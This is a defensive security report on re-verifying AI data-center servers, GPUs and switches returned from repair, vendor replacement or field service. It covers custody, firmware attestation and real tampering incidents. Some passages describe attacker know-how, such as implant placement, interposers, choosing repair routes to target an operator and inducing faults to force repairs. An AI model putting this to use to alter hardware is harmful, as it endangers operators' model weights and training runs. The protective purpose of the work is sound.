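# Re-verifying servers, GPUs and switches after repair, vendor replacement and field service

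## What acceptance testing establishes and what a repair undoes

Large artificial intelligence (AI) models run on clusters of thousands of servers, and the hardware fails often. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes sites where failures occur daily and sometimes hourly. The operator's own staff can fix some of these on the spot. For others, the unit goes back to the vendor, a vendor's technician opens it in the data hall, or a replacement arrives from stock the operator has never seen. In these last three cases, someone outside the operator's staff has an opportunity to alter hardware that will run in the cluster. Re-verification checks whether such a unit works and is secure before it goes into service.

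Little guidance has been written specifically for AI clusters. Guo and Tomlinson leave the supply chain and the people who work on the hardware largely to a separate effort, and note that AI data centers still lack established security standards of their own. Most of the usable concepts come from NIST's general work on computer security.

### The hardware

A GPU server does most of its work on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel. The motherboard holds the central processors and main memory, while a separate board holds the GPUs, commonly eight, and the fast links between them. In NVIDIA's B300 server, the two boards sit in separate trays on sliding rails. The GPU tray also holds the network cards, which connect the server to the rest of the cluster and connect directly to the GPUs. If an operator sends the tray away because of one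 faulty GPU, the network cards go with it unless someone removes them first.

A server usually belongs to several networks. NVIDIA's *Core Components* page for the earlier B200 server lists four ports for the network that joins GPUs across machines, two further cards for storage and management traffic, and a port reserved for the baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC is a small computer on the motherboard that manages the server even when its operating system is off. Administrators use it to restart and troubleshoot machines remotely. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it can also change start-up settings, install firmware and control how the machine boots. In the B300, the BMC is on its own small module. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* includes a procedure for replacing this module alongside those for fans, memory and power supplies, so routine service can replace a component that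 has extensive control over the server.

Firmware is code that is stored in a hardware component and runs below the operating system. The BMC, motherboard, GPUs, network cards and storage controllers each have their own. Guo and Tomlinson stress that malicious code in firmware survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disks. Wiping a suspect computer, the usual remedy, therefore does not remove it.

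A data-center switch, which forwards traffic between servers, is also a computer with a processor, an operating system and firmware, so the same questions arise when it comes back from repair. Newer systems are designed as whole racks. NVIDIA (2025) describes its GB200 rack as a stack of compute trays, trays of switches that link the GPUs to one another, and Ethernet switches at the top. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists the contents of a compute tray in the following generation as two central processors, four GPUs, four network adapters, another network card with its own processors, and drives, so a technician who swaps one tray replaces a whole server.

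### What an altered unit could reach

An implant is a malicious change to hardware or firmware that gives an attacker access, data or control, all of which are very valuable in an AI cluster. During training, the memory beside each GPU holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training data in use, and the gradients (the corrections training applies to the weights). Anyone who copies the weights of a finished model gets the model without paying to train it. Training data can also be valuable or confidential, and an attacker who can change it can change what the model learns.

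An attacker may also want control of a training run, though this goal is less obvious. The GPUs in a large run constantly exchange and combine gradients, so wrong values from one unit can enter the weights that all of them share. This already happens by accident. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. Small errors caused on purpose would look much like those of a defective chip, so an operator might well replace the unit without investigating further. Halting a run takes less skill, since the failure of a single server can stop one that has lasted weeks.

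What an attacker can do with an implant depends on where it is installed. An implant in a network card is on the path that gradients and weights travel, though encryption and limits on outgoing traffic would restrict what the attacker could take. One in the BMC is further from the data but can alter what the machine boots. Guo and Tomlinson name contractors among the insiders who could steal models or sabotage systems, and a repair technician is a contractor with access to the inside of the machine.

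### Acceptance and custody

Acceptance is the set of checks a unit passes before it first enters service. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), a NIST guide that tests the idea on commercial laptops and servers, places these checks between acquisition and installation and includes replacement parts as well as whole machines. At the same time, the operator should record the unit's identity, parts, firmware and physical state as a baseline for later checks.

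The guide allows customers to create such a record themselves. For compute trays with the same two processors and four GPUs, *System Hardware & Components* lists four cache drives, while NVIDIA's *Appendix B* on node configurations lists eight. Both may be right for the installations they describe, so an operator who later wants to check whether a drive has been added or is missing needs a record of the tray that was actually delivered. The record has to be made before anything breaks, because firmware versions cannot be read from a board that no longer powers up.

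Every acceptance check describes the unit at one moment. To say in March that a server accepted in January is still in order, the operator also needs evidence that nobody has altered it since, which no test run in January can provide. That evidence comes from custody, which is continuous control over who can touch a unit, with records that show it. Custody includes locked rooms, a list of the people who entered them, and a log of every chassis that someone opened. Once a tray is on a courier's van, the operator no longer has grounds for saying that it is unchanged, though it may well be.

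Custody can break even if the unit never leaves the building. A vendor's technician who works unobserved inside an open server breaks it just as a courier does. An old test result can be relied on only if custody is unbroken, and a repair usually breaks it. Even unbroken custody is not enough by itself, because an attacker who gets into the management network can rewrite firmware without touching the hardware, and some attackers have authorized physical access.

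NIST's general catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, follows similar reasoning in applying inspection for tampering to components that have left areas under the organization's control. A separate control covers configuration control over parts awaiting repair and repaired parts awaiting return to service, including time in storage. Under the catalogue, installing new hardware can also require a new integrity check of firmware and software.

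When only one part has left, its return can also put the rest of the server in doubt, because cards on a server's internal connections can often read and write main memory directly unless the operator has configured the machine to restrict them. For example, if a GPU tray comes back after two weeks that nobody can account for, the operator has some reason to doubt the motherboard too, even if it never left the rack.

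### Five claims about a returned unit

Someone who reports that a repaired unit is "fine" may mean any of the following:

1. It is the unit on record, or the particular replacement that the operator agreed to receive (identity).
2. It contains the listed parts (configuration).
3. It runs approved firmware.
4. Nobody has added or changed anything physical.
5. It works.

These claims need different evidence. Serial numbers and cryptographic keys help verify a device's identity, and an inventory helps verify its configuration. For firmware, the operator can ask for attestation, a signed report in which the device states its identity and the firmware it has measured. Checking for physical additions requires inspecting the boards. Diagnostics, the test programs that a vendor runs after a repair, address only the last claim, but an operator can easily mistake a good result for evidence of the others.

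In a hypothetical case, one GPU in a tray fails and the operator sends the tray to the vendor's workshop. It comes back two weeks later with a report showing that it passed every test of memory, arithmetic, links between GPUs, network ports, temperature and power draw. The operator repeats the tests on arrival and gets the same result.

The diagnostics return the same clean report when nothing is wrong and in each of the following four cases. The workshop may have returned a different tray of the same model, which passes if it is sound, whatever its serial number. It may have returned the right tray after a technician replaced one network card with an identical model from an unknown source. The card may be the original but have altered firmware that forwards traffic at full speed and occasionally copies some of it, which the test misses because it measures speed and errors. Finally, somebody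 may have soldered a tiny circuit to the board that only listens on a few wires, and its power draw could be hidden by the normal variation between boards.

Diagnostic programs are designed to find faults. They feed known inputs to the hardware and compare the outputs and sensor readings with expected values. An attacker who tampers with a tray wants it returned to the cluster, and a tray that fails goes back to the workshop or to scrap, so the attacker has good reason to leave the tested behaviour unchanged. Some readings also pass through the firmware of the component under test, and altered firmware could falsify them.

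A failed test gives some information about the other claims. NIST lists performance outside the specification among the possible signs of tampering or counterfeit parts. Diamond and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A company buys replacement servers from a familiar reseller and installs them in a hurry, with the reseller's technicians helping at night. The company's existing practice includes a hardware test before deployment, but the servers still go live. Staff then notice that the machines are slow, and two weeks of load tests measure a 25% loss in performance. Meanwhile, the security team sees the servers contacting addresses in countries where the company does no business. A laboratory eventually finds counterfeit components and embedded malware. Because the case is invented, it is not evidence of how often such things happen. It also somewhat favours the defender, because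 the counterfeit parts performed poorly. If they had performed well, only the network traffic would have revealed the attack.

A clean diagnostic report establishes only that the tray gave the expected answers to the test's inputs while the test was running. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass today's manufacturing tests and go on to produce wrong results silently.

### Authorized and unauthorized changes

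Security specialists would call the first four claims together *integrity*, a word with several meanings. NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* lists more than twenty definitions from its publications. One is the "quality of being complete and unaltered", which no repaired machine can meet because repair alters it. Many of the others rule out only improper or unauthorized alteration, although most of them concern data. NIST's *system integrity* entry is more useful for machines. It describes a system that performs its intended function unimpaired and is "free from unauthorized manipulation of the system, whether intentional or accidental". Under this definition, a server with a new GPU can have integrity, but a server on which a technician has loaded the wrong firmware does not, even if it was an accident.

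So the question about a repaired unit is whether an authorized person approved every change. Answering it requires the unit's history, or provenance. NIST's *provenance* entry defines this as the chronology of a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes, which may include the people and processes behind those changes. An older definition in the same entry adds that every change to a baseline should be traceable to specific actors, places or activities. For the hypothetical tray, that means a record of when it left, who carried it, which workshop opened it, which GPU the workshop removed and which it put in, what firmware it installed, and where the tray was kept before it was returned.

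NIST leaves each organization to decide which changes count as authorized. A workable rule is that a change is authorized when the operator or the operator's delegate has approved that specific change. Everything else is unauthorized, including changes that turn out to be harmless. Many changes made during repairs are legitimate. Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU baseboard* tells technicians that they might need to update firmware or drivers after replacing a component, so a correct repair can leave the unit with a new board and new code, neither of which will match the baseline.

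The operator can then check the returned unit against the baseline and cross off the differences that the approved repair explains. Any remaining difference needs an explanation, and so does any approved change that is missing. For example, if the invoice lists a replacement for the fifth GPU but all eight serial numbers are the old ones, either the paperwork is wrong or the workshop did something other than what it reported. Once the operator has accepted the changes, they have to update the baseline, or the next repair will start from a false record.

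This reconciliation is more useful when the operator's approval is precise. An approval to "replace the BMC module" covers any module of the right type, including one that somebody altered before it reached the workshop. An approval that names the serial number and the exact firmware covers one module in one state, which the checks can confirm or contradict. Even a precise approval does not help with a change that no check can detect. The soldered circuit in the example appears in no inventory and reports no firmware version, so the two ledgers would still match with it in place.

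## The four routes by which repaired hardware re-enters a cluster

Hardware comes back into a cluster in four ways. A workshop can repair the operator's own unit and return it, the vendor can keep the failed unit and send another, the operator can fit a spare part from stock, or a technician can do the work in the data hall. These routes often combine, as when a technician installs a replacement from the vendor. The unit that arrives may not be the one that left, so the operator needs a baseline for the arriving unit to check it against.

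Many faults need none of the four routes. The cluster in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has software that takes failing servers out of production and attempts a repair. Depending on the fault, this can be a reboot, a power cycle or a handoff to the vendor. When a fault needs new hardware, the replacement is usually a field-replaceable unit, a part designed for swapping on site, such as a power supply, network card or compute tray. *HardwareDx* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system for data-center machines, reports over 100 of these units per machine. The system prescribes a repair for a technician, taking into account what earlier attempts covered. A fault that persists can therefore lead to several visits and several new parts in the same machine.

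### Depot repair of the operator's own unit

In depot repair, the vendor or a contractor repairs the unit at a workshop outside the operator's site. The operator's staff remove the unit and a carrier takes it to the workshop, where a technician opens it and replaces the faulty parts. A carrier then brings it back. The operator does not have custody of the unit while it is away, but should already have a baseline for it.

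Arista, which makes data-center switches, aims to ship replacement hardware within ten working days of receiving a failed unit, according to its *Limited Warranty* (2018). Transport in both directions adds to that time. For AI hardware, the wait may depend on how busy the repair workshop is. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of a platform that ran training jobs on roughly 1,700 to 2,100 AI accelerators, names outside servicing schedules as the main limit on repair time.

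Operators cannot count on getting their own unit back. NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), which cover its DGX servers, allow the company to repair or replace a faulty product. Arista reserves the same choice. The network equipment maker Cisco (2025) stopped offering return-for-repair warranties to service providers in March 2018 and handles the remaining ones as exchanges. An operator who wants the original tray back, because only that tray has a baseline, probably has to negotiate for it.

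Operators cannot always do the work in-house. The DGX terms let customers swap parts that can be removed without disturbing the case, but removing the original case during self-service voids support. An operator who plans to open returned servers and inspect the boards should settle this with NVIDIA beforehand. NVIDIA also warns that a product may not be restorable to its original condition after service, so even the operator's own unit may no longer match its baseline.

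### Vendor replacement under RMA

In a vendor swap, the operator permanently exchanges the failed unit for another. Under a return merchandise authorization (RMA), a customer sends back a faulty unit and the vendor repairs or replaces it. At NVIDIA, the customer opens a support case, and an engineer confirms through troubleshooting that an RMA is needed. Cisco also requires the part number and serial number of each part before it issues an RMA.

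In the simplest version, the customer sends in the faulty item and the vendor ships a replacement after receiving it. NVIDIA's *References and Guidelines* describes this process, called a "factory RMA", for switches, network adapters and cables that have only the one-year limited warranty. The position stays empty in the meantime, which is expensive if it normally holds a server full of GPUs.

In advance replacement, the substitute arrives before the faulty unit leaves. For DGX servers, NVIDIA promises to ship a replacement by the next business day after approving the RMA, and may do so before it has the old unit. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025) include the same arrangement for its network hardware at the business-critical support level. Customers can also pay for replacement within four hours under NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services*, supplied through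 more than 50 service centers. The customer has ten days from delivery to hand the old unit to the carrier. After that, NVIDIA invoices the replacement as a purchase, unless it has agreed in writing to an extension or waived the return.

For those ten days the operator has both units on site, so staff can check the replacement before returning the original and, if the two are the same model, compare them side by side. They lose this chance if they ship the original on the first day, as a busy repair desk tends to do. If staff need longer to resolve a question about the replacement, it makes sense to ask for an extension before the deadline.

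Cisco's arrangement for switches is similar, but slower under a basic warranty. Its standard advance replacement ships within ten business days, and paid contracts shorten the wait. The customer has ten days to return the defective part, and its serial number must match the one on the request. If the part has not come back within 30 days of the replacement's arrival, Cisco may charge the full list price. Cisco therefore has a financial reason to check that it gets the right part back. The operator needs to check the incoming unit just as strictly, ideally against a serial number the vendor provides before shipping.

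These terms do not cover every GPU. Many NVIDIA GPUs are in servers that other companies build, and under the 2025 terms, customers report hardware faults in those GPUs through the server maker's RMA process. The server maker then decides what to send and where it comes from.

### Refurbished stock

NVIDIA's DGX terms let it use "new or refurbished parts or units" for repairs at its sole discretion. Cisco describes its replacements as new or functionally equivalent to new. Replacements for newer products are more likely to be new, while for older products Cisco sets up repair facilities to supply them. Cisco says it wants the old parts back because they belong to it after the exchange, and it repairs them and returns them to its working inventory. A replacement switch may therefore be a repaired unit that failed at another customer's site.

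A refurbished switch may have spent two years in another company's data hall, where administrators could install anything on it, before passing through a carrier, a workshop and a depot. The operator who receives it has no baseline from that time. The operator has no baseline for a new unit either, but fewer people have had a chance to alter it since it left the factory.

Under its quality rules for refurbishment, Cisco repairs only parts that it can restore to a state functionally equivalent to new, and removes replacement parts from inventory when they no longer meet current standards. These rules reduce the risk of a faulty replacement but barely cover tampering. Cisco also makes any engineering changes that apply to the part, so a refurbished board may legitimately differ from an older board of the same model. Inspectors will need to know which revisions to expect.

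The vendors' terms don't specify which companies do the repairs. In some jurisdictions "a NVIDIA agent" may deliver RMA services, and a "designated representative" may do Cisco's warranty work. Cisco's parts usually ship from a depot in the customer's country, but can come from another country when stock is short. An operator who wants to know who opened a replacement, and where, has to ask the vendor.

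### Parts from a spare pool

A spare pool is a stock of new or refurbished parts from which the operator or vendor draws replacements. The vendor's depots are one such pool. An operator can also keep its own. NVIDIA's support services include an option for customers to buy DGX spares from distributors and authorized partners and manage them on site. The DGX terms also give these spares RMA cover, so customers can return them to NVIDIA if they fail.

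The operator may hold a spare for months before using it, which is enough time to put it through acceptance testing and lock it away. When a part fails, the replacement then already has a baseline and unbroken custody from the day it arrived. A spare stored unopened has neither, and whoever eventually installs it will be in a hurry. If the operator refills the spares pool with refurbished parts or its own repaired units, it should keep their histories separate, because they look the same as new stock on the shelf.

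Spare capacity that is already running reduces the time pressure further. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta reserves a few GPUs as standbys and uses them when others fail. This avoids a search for new machines, which can take up to five minutes. The training job can continue while the failed server waits for a part, so nobody has to readmit the repaired server that day.

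### A technician's work on site

When a vendor's technician repairs a server on site, the server stays in the building and the work may take only a few hours. The operator gets back its own machine with at least one unfamiliar part. It has a baseline for the machine, but not for the part unless the part came from an accepted spare pool.

In some regions, NVIDIA offers on-site engineers who respond within four hours of a completed diagnostic test. It also offers a next-business-day service for its networking products. Cisco (2025) lets customers with two-hour or four-hour service schedule a field engineer at any hour, on any day. Night visits restore service sooner, but few of the operator's staff may be there to watch.

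Arista's 2016 *A-Care Services Overview* describes an on-site replacement service in the United States for remote or unattended data centers. An engineer meets the shipment, swaps the hardware and sends the original unit back. Under a related Arista service description, the same engineer also verifies that the system is working properly again. At an unattended site, the operator's staff therefore need not handle either unit, and the engineer who installs the replacement also reports that it works.

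A vendor can have access to the servers before its technician arrives. The DGX terms require customers to provide what NVIDIA reasonably needs to deliver support, which can include entry to the facility and a remote connection to the servers. The log of who opened the chassis will not include any changes that outsiders make over that connection.

NVIDIA also sells media retention services, which let customers keep certain components that may contain sensitive data instead of returning them. One version covers drives in DGX servers, and a more comprehensive one also covers other components of DGX servers and switches. Keeping the old component protects the data on it, but the replacement still needs the same checks.

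### How many units come back

Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them related to hardware. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight GPUs in each of 12,500 servers, would have roughly 29 interruptions a day. The table applies the rate to the hardware causes that matter most for repairs. PCIe is the standard connection for cards and drives inside a server.

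| Cause | Interruptions in Meta's data | Share of all interruptions | Estimated per day at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% | 6.6 |
| GPU compute | 50 | 7.4% | 2.1 |
| Other GPU parts | 9 | 1.3% | 0.4 |
| PCIe devices | 122 | 18.0% | 5.2 |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% | 1.5 |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% | 1.3 |

GPU faults come to about nine a day, or 3.3 a year for every 100 GPUs. Some of the PCIe failures also involved GPUs, so the true figure could be as high as 14 a day. It could be higher still, because Salpekar and colleagues state elsewhere that 100,000 GPUs produce a failure every 18 minutes. That is 80 failures a day, nearly three times what the rate per server implies, and with the same mix of causes about 25 of them would be GPU faults.

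Not every interruption leads to a replacement. The 37 interruptions that Meta attributed to numerical errors or silent data corruption came from only seven machines. *Leto* (2026), which proposes a way to resume training on the same hardware after a fault, explains that a GPU memory error can end a process but leave the GPU usable without a reset. It cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. If GPU faults followed those shares, the nine a day would fall to seven at the first rate and to between two and three at the second. These are rough estimates because both percentages cover failures of all kinds.

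Downtime figures also suggest that many faults end without a repair. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of two generations of NVIDIA GPUs, puts the expected time to service a failed node at 0.3 hours, mostly for clearing its work and rebooting. That is too short to send a tray to a workshop and get it back. Operators need to know how often hardware is actually exchanged. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's use of AMD GPUs, lists the hardware-swap rate separately from the training-failure rate.

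Totals at other clusters are comparable, although the definitions differ. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and many of the failures required vendor repair. If that is a share of servers, 12,500 of them would have between 8 and 21 failures a day. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs, records a fall in the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. For 12,500 machines, that would be a fall from 250 failures a day to 12 or 13. A new cluster may therefore have the most repairs at the start, when its operator has the least experience in checking returned hardware.

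For planning, a few to two dozen GPU repairs a day seems a reasonable estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. At nine a day and two weeks per repair, about 126 units would be away at any one time. It also matters to the operator whether the vendor replaces a single GPU or the whole tray. The DGX terms let NVIDIA decide whether an RMA covers a whole product or only a part. In an extreme case, where each of nine daily faults led to the exchange of a tray with eight GPUs, 72 GPUs a day would be new to the operator, or more than a quarter of the cluster over a year.

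The same machines may also come back repeatedly, and each repair breaks custody again. The operators of the BlueLM cluster found that machines with earlier failures were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and they exclude such machines before large training runs.

Switches fail far less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba data in which 0.051% of top-of-rack switches, the ones servers connect to directly, had critical errors or crashes in a month. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a network design for about 131,000 GPUs, which works out to 4,096 such switches. At Alibaba's rate, about two of them would fail each month. A reboot may be enough to fix a failed switch. During one training job on 75,000 GPUs, Araujo and colleagues had to reboot switches in the next tier up four times, and the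 one they describe in detail was forwarding traffic again within two minutes.

Cables and optical modules need attention more often. Alibaba's failure rate of 0.057% a month for the links between network cards and switches would mean 57 failures a month per 100,000 links, and designs that split each GPU's connection into several links have more links that can fail. Araujo and colleagues note that technicians repairing one link inevitably disturb its neighbors, so a technician sent to repair one cable can also disturb equipment not listed on the repair ticket.

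Few switches need repair, so there is time to check each one thoroughly, which is worthwhile because a single switch in that design connects to 256 network-card ports. It is harder to check GPU servers as thoroughly. The operators of the Beam cluster run a stress test of 2 to 2.5 hours on every server that returns from repair. Software can run that test on many servers at once, but a trained person has to examine the boards, and at nine repairs a day that work is continuous.

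## What has been altered in repair and delivery, and what could be

Anyone examining a returned unit needs to look for four kinds of change: modified firmware, a substituted part, an added part, and a device inserted between two existing parts.

When firmware has been changed, the parts are original but some of the code or settings stored in them are different, with no visible sign on the outside. The new code doesn't have to be malicious itself. In *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, the security firm NCC Group argues that using outdated firmware with known flaws is much simpler than building a hardware implant and easier to deny, and that most BMCs have many such flaws. If a workshop returns a server with an old but genuine version of the BMC firmware, the owner can't tell from the file whether the technician was careless or malicious.

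A substituted part replaces a listed part and does the same job. Examples include the network card of unknown origin in the hypothetical tray and an entire counterfeit switch. The new part may also carry altered firmware.

An added part is something the design does not include, such as a small circuit on the board or a card in an empty slot. Legitimate repairs sometimes add parts too, such as a thin wire soldered across a board to bypass a broken connection. Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?* advises inspectors who find an unexpected wire to ask the vendor whether it belongs there.

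An interposer is a device placed between two existing parts, where it can copy or change the signals that pass between them. NCC Group made one from an inexpensive microcontroller, and others fit between a processor and its memory. The original parts stay in the machine and can still identify themselves correctly, so checking each part separately may not reveal the interposer.

### Dell's replacement motherboards

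The clearest public case of contaminated repair parts in servers dates from July 2010. *PowerEdge R410 replacement motherboard contains malware?!* (peternli, 2010), a customer's post on Dell's support forum, describes a phone call from a service scheduler who said that a replacement motherboard the customer had received several weeks earlier had spyware in its management firmware. She wanted to book a technician to come at least ten business days later and remove it, but could give few technical details. The customer believed her because she knew the service tag of a server that had recently received a new board.

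On July 20, a Dell employee confirmed on the forum that the call was genuine. He wrote that Dell's quality process had found a potential problem in its stock of service motherboards, and that a small number of boards already sent to customers might contain malware. He agreed that the malware was in the embedded management firmware. Motherboards in new servers did not have the problem.

The next day he gave a different account, saying that the malware was W32.Spybot, a Windows worm, and that Dell's testers had found it in flash storage on the motherboard, not in the firmware. It affected replacement boards for the PowerEdge R310, R410, R510 and T410. Dell put the maximum exposure at less than 1% of these servers and had removed the affected boards from its service stock. The Register's *Dell warns on spyware infected server motherboards* originally placed the spyware in the firmware, but its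 updated text places it in flash storage.

The correction made the incident much less serious. Antivirus software does not normally look for malware in management firmware, but a worm in flash storage had to get into Windows first, and Dell said that all standard antivirus programs could stop it. Servers that ran other operating systems or had either of two optional management cards were safe. On the rest, the worm could spread only if someone ran an update to Dell's configuration tool or its 32-bit diagnostics, but a technician who has just installed a new motherboard might well do so.

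Dell told SecurityWeek that the worm got onto the boards from the software used to test them, which had become infected through human error. Dell knew of no customer whose systems the worm had compromised.

Nothing in these accounts shows intent. The worm was seven years old and easy to recognize, so it would have been an odd choice for a targeted attack. But almost all of the evidence comes from Dell. Columbia University's computer science department, which had nearly a hundred R410 servers, asked on the forum to borrow an affected board for study, and Dell did not reply there.

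The case shows that a vendor's service stock can be contaminated even when its factory stock is not. An R410 that was clean when the operator accepted it from the factory could have been contaminated by a repair. Weeks passed between delivery and the phone call, so some of these boards were probably already in service when Dell raised the alarm.

The warning caused confusion. Another customer wrote that they could not tell whether the call was legitimate, and a third phoned Dell and was told that no Dell employee had written the forum posts. An impostor seeking access to a server could make a similar call, so an operator who receives one should phone the vendor back on a number already on file.

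### Evidence from production, shipping and repair shops

New equipment can also arrive with malware. In April 2012, HP (2012) warned that some of its 5400 zl network switches, bought after April 30, 2011, had flash cards that might contain a trojan, a malicious program disguised as something harmless. The trojan was written for PCs and could do harm only if someone moved the card to a PC and ran the file. It did not infect the switch's operating system or affect its operation. HP did not identify the malware or its origin, according to *HP Warns of ProCurve Switches Infected With Malware* (Burt, 2012).

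The card also holds the switch's boot software and configuration files, according to techpartner.news' *HP switches shipped with malware* (2012). Some customers may therefore have had a malware file stored alongside the boot software for most of a year before HP warned them. HP offered a script or software update to delete the file, or a replacement management module.

Neither company reported a deliberate attack. The best evidence of deliberate alteration in transit is a leaked internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). It describes how staff intercepted servers, routers and other network devices being shipped to the agency's targets and took them to a secret location. They installed "beacon implants", which report back to the agency, then repackaged the devices and sent them on. One beacon made contact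 after several months, and the agency used it to explore the target's network. The newsletter ranks such operations among the most productive of the unit that ran them.

The newsletter leaves out most of the technical detail. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, written after a book made the allegations public in May 2014, notes that the document identifies no specific Cisco products, implant techniques or new vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether the implants were extra hardware, altered firmware or both. The newsletter concerns deliveries, not repairs, but a repaired server travels in the same kind of box with the same kind of carrier. At least one recipient evidently put an altered device into service.

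US authorities have also hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they suspected were going to China illegally, according to a Reuters report summarized in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025). Some trackers were as large as a smartphone and others much smaller. Most were in the packaging, but *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that some were inside the servers, which came from Dell and Super Micro. It is not known who installed them or whether the manufacturers knew. These cases show that someone can get a device into an AI server on its way to a customer, but not that the device could spy on what the server does, since a tracker needs no connection to the server's data.

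In *Shattered Trust*, Shwartz, Cohen and colleagues (2017) tested how much damage a single bad replacement part can do. They studied smartphones, whose owners often have broken screens replaced with parts of uncertain origin. They assumed that only the touch-sensing chip was malicious and that the repair technician was innocent. On a freshly reset Huawei phone with standard software, they replaced this chip with a cheap microcontroller that could imitate the user's touches.

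With the display dark, the microcontroller installed an app in 21 seconds. It also took and emailed a photograph in 14 seconds, and recorded and sent out the unlock pattern in 16. Another attack gave a remote attacker complete control of the phone in 65 seconds. That attack also relied on a flaw in the driver, the software the phone uses to communicate with the screen. A factory reset would not have removed the threat, because the malicious code ran in the replacement part and not on the phone's main processor.

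The attacks worked because the driver treated the screen as a trusted part of the phone and barely checked what it sent. Shwartz and colleagues conclude that designers should treat replacement components as untrusted. However, they did not produce a screen that would pass for a normal one, because their microcontroller was on an external circuit board connected to the phone by soldered wires. On a second device, an LG tablet, they managed only to cause a crash.

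The result applies to servers by analogy. The phone's touch chip had only a slow, narrow connection to the main processor. A malicious network card with direct access to a server's memory would give an attacker a much stronger starting position.

Physically altering a GPU board also requires skilled workers, who are not rare. About a dozen companies in China repair advanced NVIDIA GPUs that US rules bar from export there, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One company repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and another up to 200. Together they repair up to about 23 a day, close to the upper end of what a cluster of 100,000 GPUs might need. Their services include repairing circuit boards and GPU memory and replacing broken parts. The larger company charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU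 and tests its repairs in a room for 256 servers, where it recreates customers' data centers.

The report shows that board-level rework on AI hardware is a routine commercial service, though it does not suggest that any of these companies tampers with hardware. A workshop that can replace memory on a GPU board probably has the tools to solder on something else, and with a test room like this it could check that the altered board still performs normally. Designing a useful implant is much harder, and the report contains no evidence that the workshops could do it.

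### Which routes let an attacker choose the target

An implant's value depends mostly on where the altered unit ends up. An attacker can be most certain of this when a depot repairs the operator's own unit, because the repair case identifies the owner and the workshop intends to send the unit back. The unit may also be in the workshop for days. One altered server is enough, and the attacker may not need to know which rack it will go into, because servers in a large training cluster are often interchangeable. The main uncertainty is whether the vendor will send back a different unit, though someone inside the workshop could find that out.

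The destination of a vendor replacement is unknown until the vendor assigns the unit to a repair case. After that, anyone who can see the case or the shipping label knows where the unit is going. If the vendor ships by the next business day, an attacker has little time to open, alter and reclose the unit, unless they can do it during shipping.

Schneier writes in *Entries Tagged "implants"*, a collection of his posts on computer security, that Cisco reportedly responded to the NSA revelations by shipping some equipment to fake addresses. This only makes sense if interceptors choose parcels by their destination. A false address can mislead someone who relies on shipping records, but not a vendor employee who can open the customer's file.

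Someone who alters a part in a vendor's general stock usually cannot tell who will receive it. Dell's infected boards went to whichever customers needed one. If an operator receives 1% of the parts leaving a pool, an attacker would have to alter about a hundred to expect one to reach that operator, and each additional part increases the chance of discovery. An implant could stay inactive until it detected the right network, but the other 99 parts would still be in other customers' machines, where they could be discovered. The attacker's odds are better when a product has few customers, as may be the case for the newest AI servers.

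Every part in an operator's own spare pool is meant for that operator's machines. Anyone who tampers with a delivery to the pool therefore knows which organization will use the part, even if it first spends months on a shelf.

A technician working alone on site can choose which machine to alter, by reading the labels on neighboring racks and opening a server other than the one on the repair ticket. But the technician has only hours, compared with days in a workshop, may be on camera, and has given the operator a name.

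The nearest known parallel is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. RAND (2024), a report on protecting model weights from theft, cites a press account that the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant, where he allegedly plugged a USB device into the control systems or an engineer's device. The account describes a state using a service worker to get into a closed facility, though it is unconfirmed and the sabotage was done with software, not a hardware implant.

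RAND also cites criminals who posed as night janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed keyloggers, which record what people type, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The report counts maintenance and support among the ordinary ways into a sensitive site, and notes that the work need not involve the sensitive machine, as long as it is in the same room.

An attacker may be able to cause a fault instead of waiting for one. RAND describes operations that deliberately disrupt an important service so that staff, hurrying to restore it, bypass their own defenses, for example by connecting debugging devices to an isolated system. Someone who already had limited remote access to a cluster might be able to cause a failure that leads to a repair, and so choose which unit is repaired and when.

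### The likelihood of a deliberate implant

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone inserting a malicious implant into a server during repair. The best-known claims of server implants concern routes other than repair, and the companies involved dispute them. Hackaday's *Malicious Component Found on Server Motherboards Supplied to Numerous Companies* (2018) summarizes a Bloomberg report that a factory had added tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards, some of which reached Apple and Amazon. Both companies denied the report.

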